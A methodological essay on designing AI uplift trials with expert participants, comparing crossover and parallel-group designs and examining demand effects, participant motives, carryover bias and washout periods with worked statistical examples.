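Many economists use separate groups partly to keep participants from guessing the hypothesis. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, also used separate groups in a small experiment on writing with AI. All 21 writers had the same chatbot, but some saw a warning that detection software would scan their work. Tabach reasoned that people who saw only one version would "have nothing to compare against", and described the study as research on how people use AI writing tools. When Tabach asked the writers afterwards what the study was about, none of them guessed the hypothesis.

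That answer is weaker evidence than it sounds. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants don't want to spoil their data by admitting that they saw through the experiment, and researchers don't want to hear it. Corneille and Lush cite a study in which researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, yet none admitted knowing it when interviewed at the end. Still, Tabach's writers had no obvious way to discover that some people saw a warning and others didn't.

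Participants in a parallel-group uplift trial can usually find out about the other condition. Consent forms for randomised trials often describe both arms, so the people without AI know that the other group has it. The same bias formula then applies. If the group with the chatbot tries harder and the group without it slackens, the averages are 63 and 47 and the estimate is 16, just as in the crossover. Participants have no earlier score from the other condition to measure themselves against, but they can still guess which group is supposed to do better.

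Leaving the chatbot out of the consent form would not hide it completely. The team has to stop the control group from using AI, and a rule against AI strongly hints at what the other group has. The group with the chatbot can also see that the team is interested in it. If only that group responds, and its average rises by three points to 63 while the control group's stays at 50, the estimate is 13 points instead of 10. A parallel-group trial hides the contrast only when participants don't know about the other arm, and even then people with AI may try to make the AI look good.

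Learning that they are in the control group can also change how people behave. Orne describes a sensory deprivation experiment in which nobody was cut off from sights or sounds. All participants spent four hours in the same well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. The researchers gave one group release forms and a red panic button. They told another ten people that they were controls and gave them no button. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% threshold. The panic button may have mattered more than telling people they were controls.

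In an uplift trial, people without AI may react with the compensatory rivalry or resentful demoralisation described earlier. Rivalry is also known as the John Henry effect, after the steel worker of American legend. According to Laerd Dissertation's *Diffusion (or imitation) of treatments*, Henry knew that his output would be compared with a steam drill's, worked hard enough to beat it, and died of the exertion. A programmer who has read that AI will soon replace programmers might feel a milder form of this rivalry. The control group might also become demoralised, particularly if they face a long day with a search engine while colleagues try out a new model.

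Participants can have these reactions just from knowing that other people have something better, even if they don't guess what the researchers want. If rivalry adds four points to the 50 that the control group would otherwise score, the estimated uplift falls from 10 to 6. If demoralisation takes four points away, the estimate rises to 14.

It isn't clear how often either reaction happens. A blogger for the World Bank's Development Impact, asked whether any development experiment had found a John Henry effect, could think of no great examples. A crossover should provoke less resentment, because everyone gets the chatbot in one session. Experts who have it first may be the exception, since having to manage without it afterwards could feel like a loss.

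Greenwald also disputes that separate groups should be the standard for judging other designs. In a reaction-time experiment, participants wait for a signal and then press a button. If the wait is always the same, they learn when to be ready, so a single condition creates expectations of its own. Greenwald therefore recommends asking which design better resembles the situation researchers want to understand. Professionals who switch between AI and their own tools all day resemble participants in a crossover trial. Someone who has a chatbot throughout a long project and never compares it with anything is more like a participant in a parallel-group trial, and this seems closer to the situations behind most worries about misuse.

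However, Greenwald gives context effects priority over statistical efficiency when they could interfere with the test of a hypothesis. On that view, needing 32 people instead of 126 would not be enough reason to choose a crossover if seeing both conditions changed how the experts worked.

### Why experts may guess more and care more

Orne expected the cues in an experiment to work differently on people with different knowledge and experience. A procedure whose purpose is obvious to psychology students might mean nothing to soldiers. Security experts are probably closer to the psychology students, because many of them follow new model releases and have tested a few models, so they may recognise an uplift trial from the invitation. Orne also counted rumours about the research as cues, and rumours spread easily in a small profession where a participant may know someone who took part last month.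 All this is inference, since there seems to be no study of how often experts guess the purpose of an uplift trial.

Experts also have more reason to care about the result than a student who takes part for an hour's pay. An expert who fears losing work to AI may want the chatbot to do badly, while one who believes AI is dangerous may want a high uplift on record so that regulators act. de Quidt and colleagues treat such preferences about a study's findings as separate from the wish to please an experimenter, and give the example of survey respondents who misreport their income in the hope of qualifying for a programme. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because making the research team seem neutral won't deter an expert who wants to influence regulators. The formula for the size of the bias is the same whatever the motive.

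Professional pride could also make people use AI less than they should. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people online to classify 50 blurred pictures. After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Almog told half of them that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. Those participants used the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less and were 2.7 points less accurate.

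In the formula, this would be a negative shift with AI, so a trial that made participants self-conscious about relying on the chatbot would understate uplift. Almog suspects the effect would be stronger among people who know each other and in work that people associate with skill or intelligence. Both could be true of a security expert whose screen the research team records, particularly if the team includes a former colleague.

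On the other hand, experts may be unusually careful to give an honest result because they understand what it is for. Orne thought that cues influenced participants most when they conveyed a study's purpose without being obvious. Participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter expects tend to "lean over backwards to be honest", and a crossover uplift trial makes its purpose very obvious. But Orne also warned that such participants can overcorrect. An expert anxious not to exaggerate the chatbot's usefulness might ignore a good suggestion from it.

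## How much does knowing the hypothesis change behaviour?

In online experiments, participants who learn the hypothesis usually behave much like those who don't. Participants change their behaviour more when researchers openly ask for a particular result, especially if they can produce it by making less effort. But nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and tasks that last a few minutes, so it does not establish how security experts would behave in a trial that gives them a whole day for each network.

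### How many participants guess the hypothesis

Psychologists often avoid within-subject designs because they expect participants to guess the hypothesis. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, tested this belief using three well-known judgement experiments that had originally used separate groups. They showed 72 psychology students both versions of each experiment and asked what the researcher hoped to find. In the custody experiment, participants choose which of two parents should get custody of a child in one version, and which should be denied it in the other. In the disease experiment, one version describes two health programmes by how many people they would save, and the other by how many would die.

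Only 7% of the students guessed the custody hypothesis, 32% guessed the disease hypothesis, and 3% guessed the hypothesis of the remaining experiment, about lotteries. These rates are low even though the marking was lenient; in the custody case, an answer only had to mention that the wording would affect the results. The students also had little idea how badly they had done, and a quarter of them called the custody experiment completely transparent. So did 54% of 46 members of a society for research on decision-making.

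The hypothesis of an uplift trial is probably much easier to guess. Lambdin and Shaffer also gave the students a made-up experiment with a deliberately obvious hypothesis, to check that they understood the task, and 88% identified the hypothesis. A crossover with a chatbot seems closer to this experiment than to one that subtly changes the wording.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Experts in a crossover may not change their behaviour even if they all know what the team is testing. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, participants chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some first read that people were expected to prefer an outlet friendly to their own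 party. In one survey, others read the opposite prediction.

On average, knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to the results. The news experiment is the closest of the five to a crossover, because each participant saw two stories side by side and could compare the outlets. Knowing the hypothesis did not strengthen the effect there either. It seemed to weaken the effect in one run, but not in the next.

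Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus did change some results. One experiment asked whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and the effect of describing the country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on welfare, the effect grew by 5 points, which was borderline statistically significant. The bonus had no detectable effect on participants from Qualtrics, a survey company. Some Mechanical Turk participants were evidently able to give answers that supported the hypothesis, but did so only when paid.

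*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a similar pattern on Prolific, another recruitment platform. One experiment used a moral dilemma, and another used an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was for, but did not change their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

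A less comforting explanation for such results is that many participants don't read the instructions. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relays this objection to Mummolo and Peterson's work from a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's own figures support it. Of the participants given no information, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the two experiments that compared a hint with a full statement of the hypothesis, the full statement raised the share of correct answers by only 14 and 19 percentage points.

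This makes the evidence less reassuring for a crossover. Suppose stating the hypothesis makes 19 more people in every hundred aware of it, and each of them shifts their answer by 10 points. The average moves by less than 2 points, which could easily go undetected in a survey. In a trial where everyone knows the hypothesis, the same reaction would move the average by the full 10 points.

Mummolo and Peterson identified good guessers, participants who had worked out the purpose of an earlier experiment unaided, and compared their results in the next experiment with everyone else's. The treatment effect was about 18 percentage points among the others and 6 points larger among the good guessers, a difference that could be due to chance. Good guessers made up 38% of this sample, so even if demand effects caused the whole difference, they would have raised the average effect only from about 18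 points to 21. When Mummolo and Peterson subtracted 3 points from each of 40 published effects, only two lost statistical significance. But if everyone in a trial were a good guesser, the effect would, on the same assumption, rise by a third, from 18 points to 24.

### Pushing participants in both directions

Nobody can observe how participants would behave if they had no wish to please the researchers. de Quidt and colleagues therefore asked some participants for higher responses and others for lower ones, and assumed that behaviour without that wish lay between the two. This works if the requests are stronger than any hints already in the experiment, and if participants on average do what they are asked instead of the opposite.

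"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested how much participants change their behaviour when told what the researchers expect or want. About 19,000 people took part online in 11 tasks, most of them economic games such as dividing a dollar with a stranger. Some were told that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. Others were told that they would do the researchers a favour by doing more, or less. The average difference between participants told "more" and those told "less" was 0.13 SD with the expectation message and 0.6 SD with the favour message. With the favour message, the difference ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 SD depending on the task.

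The gap also gives a rough idea of the worst bias that a push of the same strength could cause in an uplift trial, since experts who favour the chatbot would try to do well with it and badly without it. At ρ = 0.5, a crossover with 24 experts estimates uplift with a standard error of about 0.20 SD. If the chatbot had no effect, a bias of 0.13 SD would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 10%. With 200 experts, the chance would be about 45%, because a trial of that size is precise enough to detect the bias. A bias of 0.6 SD would raise the chance to about 84% even with 24 experts.

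Winichakul and colleagues found something similar when they ran a worst-case test in a laboratory and on two online platforms. Pushing the two conditions in opposite directions never removed or reversed a real effect, but it did produce false positives in larger online samples. An AI company running a large trial to show that its model gives no uplift faces the same risk, because a small shift in participants' behaviour could make the model look helpful.

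The task most relevant to an uplift trial is the one that required effort. Participants alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received $1 for taking part, and some also earned a cent for every 100 points. The table shows average scores with the strong push, calculated from the published averages.

| Payment for points | Asked to work less hard | No request | Asked to work harder |
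|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,020 | 1,364 | 1,620 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 1,796 | 1,904 | 1,968 |

Without a bonus, people scored about 25% lower when researchers asked them to work less hard and about 19% higher when asked to work harder. A bonus of around 20 cents for the whole task reduced these changes to about 6% and 3%. Scores under the two requests differed by 0.78 SD without the bonus and 0.23 SD with it. A weaker version of the requests had no detectable effect on effort, with or without the bonus.

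de Quidt and colleagues also calculated how far demand effects could have distorted their estimate of what the bonus did. The bonus raised scores by 0.69 SD. To find the lowest plausible figure, they compared bonus earners who had been asked to slow down with unpaid participants who had been asked to speed up, and for the highest figure they did the reverse. With the weak push, the range was 0.67 to 0.75 SD. With the strong push, it was 0.23 to 1.21 SD, so the bonus still clearly increased effort, but its true effect could have been a third of the estimate or about 75% larger than it. An economist who only wants to know whether bonuses work could live with that. For a regulator deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, the size of the effect matters as much as its direction.

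In a separate experiment, 999 people played an economic game twice, the second time with a strong request to choose higher or lower. About 65% moved in the direction requested, 30% didn't change their choice, and only 5% did the opposite. These were strangers with no stake in the result, so the share who do the opposite might well be higher among experts who dislike AI or the company behind the trial.

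### Comparing the two designs directly

Demand effects are only one reason a within-subject design might give a different answer from separate groups. Researchers can test for a difference, whatever its cause, by running the same experiment both ways. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, did this in six survey studies of political opinion. Designs that measured each participant more than once tended to give the same results as the usual single measurement, and were substantially more precise.

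Their paper had been cited 198 times by January 2025, according to *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), and 88 of those citations did nothing except justify a repeated-measures design. Jordan and colleagues also pointed out that the paper's conclusion rested on six experiments with fairly professional survey-takers. When they tested six classic political science experiments on three types of sample, they again found little bias, although repeated measurement slightly weakened the effects. A similar weakening in an uplift trial would make the AI look less useful than it is.

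Lambdin and Shaffer made the same comparison with 89 students, who answered both versions of the three judgement experiments in a random order. As in any crossover, the first answers alone make up an experiment with separate groups. In all three experiments, analysing only the first answers led to the same conclusion as comparing each student's two answers.

The conclusions matched, but the size of the effect in the disease experiment did not. Among first answers, 76% of students chose the safer programme when they read about lives saved and 27% when they read about deaths, a gap of 49 percentage points. With both answers included, the gap was 28 points. Subtracting the first answers from the published totals gives second-answer shares of about 48% and 40%, so the gap was only about 8 points among students who had already answered the other version. In the custody experiment the gap hardly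 changed, and in the lottery experiment it grew.

Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, describe the usual explanation for such a drop, which is that people notice the two questions are really the same and adjust their second answer to be consistent. They can do this without thinking about what the researcher wants. An expert has no similar reason to get the same result with and without a chatbot. But the disease experiment shows that two designs can lead to the same conclusion about whether an effect exists and still give very different estimates of its size, and a significance test on a small sample may not detect the difference.

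### Pretending that an AI is helping

People can easily change their survey answers on request, but improving their problem-solving is harder. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested whether people solve problems better when they believe an AI is helping them. Participants unscrambled letters to form English words. The researchers told some participants that a system would adjust the difficulty to suit them, but no such system existed.

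Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people for an experiment with separate groups and analysed data from 255, after excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions or barely attempted the task. They described all three conditions to everyone, then told each person which one they were in. One group supposedly had an AI that read stress and heart rate from their webcam, another had a system that responded to their mistakes, and a control group had no help. Everyone got the same 20 puzzles, with 45 seconds for each.

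People who believed the system responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the control group, and afterwards still thought they had. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, and the control group solved 70.6%. The webcam story didn't clearly raise expectations, and the group given that story solved 67.6%. None of the differences in performance were statistically significant.

The other experiment was a crossover in which each participant solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in either order. Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75.

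| | Told that an AI was helping | Told that they had no help |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles they expected to solve, out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Puzzles they solved, out of 40 | 24.5 | 24.3 |

Participants expected the supposed AI to help them solve about three more puzzles, but they solved practically the same number with it as without it. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with it higher. Experienced software developers in a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, were similarly wrong about how much real AI tools had helped them. If an uplift trial asks experts how much the chatbot helped, the answers may mostly reflect what they believed beforehand.

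Kosch and colleagues cite several earlier studies with the same split between beliefs and performance. Players who were told a game adapted to them found it more immersive, though it didn't adapt. People who expected to receive Ritalin, a drug that improves concentration, thought they had improved, but their test scores had not. A review of 130 medical studies found placebo effects mainly in what patients reported rather than in objective measurements.

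However, the crossover experiment was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect on performance. Kosch and colleagues planned it assuming that the difference between a person's two scores would have an SD of 10 percentage points, which would have let them detect an effect of 2.8 points. The published results imply an SD of about 25 points. At that SD, an experiment with 75 participants has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 8 points, or 0.4 SD. A 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly −5 to +6 points. The results also imply a within-person correlation of only about 0.2, even with 40 puzzles in each session, which is another reason not to assume a high ρ when planning a crossover.

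Participants who expected the biggest benefit from the supposed AI tended to improve the most with it, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance. But performance could also have shaped expectations, because participants stated their expectations for the second session after finishing the first. Someone who had struggled without the AI could have hoped to do better with it, and then improved through practice.

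The puzzles also gave participants little opportunity to work longer on a word because they trusted the AI, or to give up early because they didn't have it. Such changes in persistence are the most plausible way for an expectation to affect performance on a skilled task.

### What applies to a day-long expert task?

Participants can easily change a rating or a choice in a game, but an expert can't break into a network just by wanting to help the researchers. Uplift trials should therefore avoid much of the bias seen in surveys, at least when the team scores what participants achieve rather than what they report.

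An expert can still stop early, though. Suppose that experts have up to eight hours for each network, and that an expert who hasn't yet got in has the same chance of doing so each hour. With no time limit, getting in would take them eight hours on average without the chatbot and four with it. The table shows how many would succeed within the session, depending on when the others give up.

| Give up with the chatbot after | Give up without it after | Succeed with it | Succeed without it | Estimated uplift |
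|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 86% | 63% | 23 points |
| 8 hours | 7 hours | 86% | 58% | 28 points |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 86% | 39% | 47 points |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 63% | 63% | 0 points |

If experts give up one hour early in the session without the chatbot, the estimated uplift rises by about a fifth. If they give up at lunchtime, it doubles. Experts who lose patience with the chatbot after four hours would make it look useless. This can happen without anyone faking anything, and some experts might not realise they had tried less hard in one session than in the other.

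The key-pressing experiment suggests that this could be a problem. Experts paid a fixed fee for the day are in much the same position as the participants who received no bonus for their points, and those participants responded far more to what the researchers wanted. But they did so only when the researchers asked for a favour, and a competent team would never ask experts to do badly without the chatbot. Professionals may also have a reputation to protect, which would discourage them from giving up while a colleague is watching.

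Inattention is another reason to be careful with the online results. De Quidt and colleagues ran two of their games with a nationally representative US panel, and about 65% of the panel failed a simple attention check. Those who passed responded significantly more to the researchers' wishes. Security experts who have set aside two days for a trial will probably read the instructions, so they may respond more than the average survey participant.

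A 2026 review by de Quidt and colleagues concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects in economic experiments. But one of the precautions economists take is to use separate groups, which a crossover does not do. These experiments also measure the wish to please a researcher, and reveal little about experts who have their own reasons to want a high or low result.

The best evidence would come from telling a random half of the experts in an AI trial the hypothesis, or at least from recording who guessed it and comparing their results with everyone else's. AI-assistance experiments have so far produced little evidence of either kind. Almog's picture-classification experiment, described earlier, comes close, because people relied less on an AI when they thought someone would review how often they had followed it. In Tabach's writing experiment, people who had seen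 the warning about detection software copied from the chatbot nearly as much as those who had not. Nobody guessed the hypothesis, though, so Tabach could not compare people who knew it with those who didn't.

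## What carries over from one condition to the next?

An expert who learns a new attack from the chatbot on Monday still knows it when working without the chatbot on Tuesday. This carryover can happen even when participants are honest, haven't guessed the hypothesis and don't want a particular result.

The simplest thing that can carry over is a fact about the task. If both practice networks run the same outdated mail server, an expert who found the weakness in the first network will look there first in the second. This problem was extreme in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), where participants did the same practical task, such as making tea or a dessert quesadilla, once unaided, once with paper instructions and once with an AI guide. The researchers used all six possible orders of the conditions, but anyone who has made the quesadilla once knows the steps,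 so they also distinguished first attempts from repeats.

The chatbot may also teach an expert a method that works on many networks, or the expert may get so used to asking it for commands that they are slow to write their own and resent working without it. A day of unaided work may leave people more tired than a day with help, and fatigue that depends on which condition came first is carryover, not a period effect.

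### Why a drug washes out and knowledge does not

Medical researchers deal with carryover by leaving a washout period between treatments, long enough for the body to clear the first drug. This seems to work. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments: Benefits and Perils* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) cites an analysis by D'Angelo, who tested 324 drug crossover trials for carryover on two measures, using a 10% significance threshold. If none of the trials had carryover, about 32 would test positive on each measure by chance. D'Angelo found 37 on one measure and 34 on the other.

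The body removes a drug at a fairly predictable rate, but nobody knows how long it takes to forget a hacking technique. Vegas and colleagues argue that a washout can't remove carryover in software experiments because programmers can't unlearn a technique, and some trace may remain even when they seem to have forgotten it. They give the example of programmers who have tried writing tests before code, who may keep thinking about tests first after researchers tell them to return to the old way.

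A gap between sessions helps with tiredness, and probably with frustration, so our team would be sensible to leave at least a night between the two networks. A gap of several months would be less sensible, because experts could spend it practising what the chatbot taught them or using other AI systems at work.

Radiology is a partial exception. In a typical study of AI for reading scans, radiologists examine the same images twice, several weeks apart, once with the AI's markings and once without. By the second reading they have seen many other scans and have probably forgotten most of the ones in the study. But the gap only deals with memory of particular images. A radiologist who learned from the AI to check a part of the lung that they used to skip will probably still check it a month later. A team that gives each expert two different networks already avoids most of the memory problem that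 the gap solves.

Moods can carry over too. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment comparing two programming languages, Java and Scala, with people who knew only Java. Those who began with Scala might get stuck and start the Java session fed up, while those who began with Java would start the Scala session in a better mood, so Java could look worse than it is.

Researchers have mostly ignored carryover. Vegas and colleagues examined 38 papers that reported crossovers in software engineering between 2012 and 2014, and none dealt with carryover in its design or analysis. Two mentioned it, but confused it with ordinary practice or fatigue. Vegas and colleagues recommended that researchers use separate groups, account for carryover in the design and analysis, or at least discuss how it might have affected the results. Frattini and colleagues later checked 67 crossovers reported in papers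 that cited these guidelines. Two included carryover in the statistical model, six tested for it separately, and 17 acknowledged it as a possible problem. Only three had a washout period, which lasted 30 minutes in one experiment and a day in another.

Balancing the order of conditions works well if learning and fatigue are the same whichever condition comes first. Some researchers seem to assume that balancing is enough. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), each participant completed one programming task with AI and another without. To control for learning, fatigue and task differences, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four sequences that covered both orders of the conditions and both orders of the tasks.

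### How unequal carryover changes the estimate

*A scientific review on advances in statistical methods for crossover design* (Koner, 2024) sets out the usual model. Let u be the true uplift and π the period effect. Let λ_A be the carryover from an AI session into the unaided session after it, and λ_B the carryover from an unaided session into the AI session after it. Suppose that our experts would average 50 points in a first session without AI, and that u = 10, π = 3, λ_A = 6 and λ_B = 2.

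| Order | First session | Second session | With AI minus without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 50 + u = 60 | 50 + π + λ_A = 59 | u − π − λ_A = 1 |
| No AI first | 50 | 50 + u + π + λ_B = 65 | u + π + λ_B = 15 |

The crossover estimate is the average of the two differences:

estimated uplift = u − (λ_A − λ_B)/2

In the example this is 10 − (6 − 2)/2, or 8 points. The earlier calculation with carryover c is the case where λ_A = c and λ_B = 0.

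Equal carryover does not bias the estimated treatment effect. If λ_A and λ_B were both 6, the two differences would be 1 and 19, and their average would be the correct 10. The team would only overestimate how much experts improve with practice, because carryover that is the same in both orders looks like a period effect. If λ_A were 2 and λ_B were 6, the estimated treatment effect would be 12 instead of 10.

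The direction of the bias therefore depends on what persists.

| What persists | Likely carryover | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the task | Raises both λ_A and λ_B | About right if both rise equally |
| A method the AI taught | Raises λ_A | Too low |
| Fatigue from working unaided | Lowers λ_B | Too low |
| Reliance on the AI | Lowers λ_A | Too high |
| Frustration at losing the AI | Lowers λ_A | Too high |

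Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, a blog post on the statistics of crossovers, notes that carryover usually makes a treatment look less effective than it is. That makes sense for a drug that is still working when the patient starts the next one, but it is not a safe assumption for a chatbot, because reliance and frustration make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

A team could avoid λ_A altogether by having everyone work without the chatbot first, as Meta did in a hacking trial. The estimate then comes from the table's second order alone:

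estimated uplift = u + π + λ_B

In the example, a fixed order gives 15 points instead of 10, because the estimate includes the whole period effect and all of λ_B. A fixed order is less biased than a crossover only if π + λ_B is smaller in size than half the difference between λ_A and λ_B. That might be true of experts so experienced that they learn almost nothing from one more network.

### Why a small trial cannot detect carryover

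Researchers can test for carryover by comparing experts' total scores between the two orders. Each expert works once with the chatbot and once without it, so the total includes the uplift and the period effect once each in either order, and only the carryover differs. In the example, the experts who start with the chatbot total 60 + 59 = 119 points on average, and the others total 50 + 65 = 115. The 4-point gap is the difference in carryover, λ_A − λ_B.

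Experts' totals still include the differences in skill that a crossover normally removes. One expert's total has variance 2σ²(1+ρ). With half the experts in each order, the gap between the average totals has variance 8σ²(1+ρ)/N. For 24 experts at ρ = 0.5, the standard error of this gap is 0.71 SD, compared with 0.20 SD for the uplift estimate.

If scores have an SD of 20 points, the 4-point gap is 0.2 SD. Even at a lenient 10% significance threshold, a trial with 24 experts would detect it about 11% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate. The team would need about 1,850 experts for an 80% chance of detecting it. Carryover is estimated less precisely than uplift, and the difference grows as each participant's scores in the two conditions become more correlated. The standard error for carryover is three and a half times the one for uplift at ρ = 0.5, and six times at ρ = 0.8.

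A positive result would also be hard to interpret. As Koner explains, a two-session crossover produces only four averages, one for each session in each order. Estimating the overall level, the uplift and the period effect uses up three of these, which leaves one for everything else. Suppose the chatbot is slow on the first day because too many people are using it. The experts who have it that day score lower than those who have it on the second day, and the gap between the two groups' totals can't be distinguished from carryover. Chance could produce the same gap by putting the stronger experts in one order.

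Adding a carryover term to the statistical model doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, a model that allowed for both period effects and carryover had no more power than a comparison of the first sessions. With that model, the team would gain no power from asking every expert to attack a second network.

### The rise and fall of the two-stage procedure

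For decades, the standard advice was to test for carryover anyway. In 1965, the statistician Grizzle proposed the two-stage procedure. The analyst first compares the totals, using a 10% threshold because the test is so weak. If the result is not significant, the analyst compares each person's two scores, as in any crossover. If it is significant, the analyst discards the data from the second session and analyzes the first as a parallel-group trial.

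The procedure became textbook advice and routine in drug companies. When Senn joined one in 1987, its programmers had already automated it, so an analyst only had to supply the data to get a p-value. Senn refused to use it, at first because failing to find carryover in a weak test is no evidence that there is none.

In 1989, Freeman showed that the procedure had a worse flaw, which was that it produced too many false positives even without carryover. If chance puts the stronger experts in the group that starts with the chatbot, that group's totals are higher, so the first test is positive even though there is no carryover. The analyst then discards the comparison of each expert with themselves, which the imbalance can't affect, and keeps only the first session, in which the stronger experts had the chatbot. The same imbalance that made the test positive therefore also makes the estimated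 uplift too high.

Senn illustrated this by simulating 1,000 crossover trials with 24 people each and a ρ of 0.7. The two treatments were equally good and nothing carried over, so about 50 trials should have found a difference at the 5% threshold. The normal crossover analysis found a difference in 50 trials, the first session alone in 53, and the two-stage procedure in 91. In 99 trials, the first stage of that procedure reported carryover, so the second stage compared only the first sessions. Nearly half of those comparisons (48) gave a false positive.

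In another article, *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (2022), Senn complains that people still use the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper refuted it. For example, *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a trial of a dementia drug, found significant carryover on a calculation test, so it used only the first treatment period for that test. It used both periods for two other tests that showed no significant carryover.

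*Clinical trial of insulin-like growth factor-1 in Phelan-McDermid syndrome*, a crossover with ten people, compared participants' totals to check that the washout had worked. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of that comparison would be 1.1 SD, so a non-significant result would be almost no evidence that the washout had succeeded.

Statisticians have tried to find a replacement. Freeman favoured a Bayesian analysis by Grieve, which combines the data with prior assumptions about how large carryover might be. Koner points out that if the analyst assumes nothing about carryover, this method estimates the effect from the first session alone. Grieve, commenting on Senn's post, now considers the approach flawed because it treats carryover as unrelated to the treatment's effect, even though carryover is extremely unlikely to be larger than that effect.

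That is probably right for most drugs but less certain for AI. An expert might learn a valuable technique from the chatbot in the last half hour of the first session, too late to use it, and then break into the second network with it the next day. The chatbot would have helped a great deal, but only in the session where the expert didn't have it.

Senn advises choosing a crossover only when there are good reasons, from outside the trial's data, to believe that carryover is negligible. *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?* argues that no statistical model is a satisfactory substitute if researchers can't defend this assumption. According to *The AB/BA crossover*, measuring people before each session doesn't solve the problem either. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence. An adequate washout may not exist when the AI system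 being tested teaches people something.

A third session would make carryover easier to measure. Half the experts could work once with the chatbot and then twice without it, and the other half once without it and then twice with it. With 24 experts and ρ = 0.5, comparing each expert's second and third sessions would reduce the standard error of the estimate of λ_A − λ_B from 0.71 SD to about 0.20 SD. This calculation assumes that the carryover from a session with AI is the same whether or not the expert has AI in the next one, but a technique learned from the chatbot helps someone who has lost the chatbot much more than someone who can ask it again. Senn, D'Angelo and Potvin, in *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence*, report that statisticians agree that testing for carryover before analysing a two-session crossover is harmful, but still disagree about longer designs.

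### What happens when people lose access to AI

Whether λ_A is positive or negative for AI is partly an empirical question. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems with or without a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

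People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, while the control group solved 74%, a gap of 0.45 SD. The assistant users also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although skipping had no advantage because there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

Part of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, where weak participants could get answers from the assistant. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI group got the assistant. It also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions they had already seen and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap shrank to 0.20 SD (71% against 77%), and the difference in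 skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment found a similar loss in reading comprehension.

These groups come close to measuring carryover, because they let us compare unaided work after AI with unaided work after no AI. If λ_A − λ_B were −0.20 SD in a crossover, the uplift estimate would be 0.10 SD too high. At −0.45 SD, it would be about 0.22 SD too high, almost half of the 0.5 SD uplift our team might hope to detect.

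Those figures depend on a questionable assumption. The control group had just practised 11 or 12 problems unaided, so some of the gap may come from what they learned rather than from harm done by the AI. That practice would help less in a session with an assistant that supplies complete answers. If it didn't help there at all, and the AI's only harm was to take the practice away, a crossover would have no bias from this source.

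How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap, although their scores on the easy problems at the start were similar. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising maths with GPT-4 lowered high school students' later unaided performance, but a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

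Security experts would differ from people in a ten-minute session with fractions. They know they will lose the chatbot, and they have years of unaided practice. The fractions session also gives people little chance to learn a new method, whereas a chatbot that shows an expert an unfamiliar way into a network could easily have a positive λ_A. Since λ_A could plausibly be positive or negative, a team can't simply subtract a standard correction from its result.

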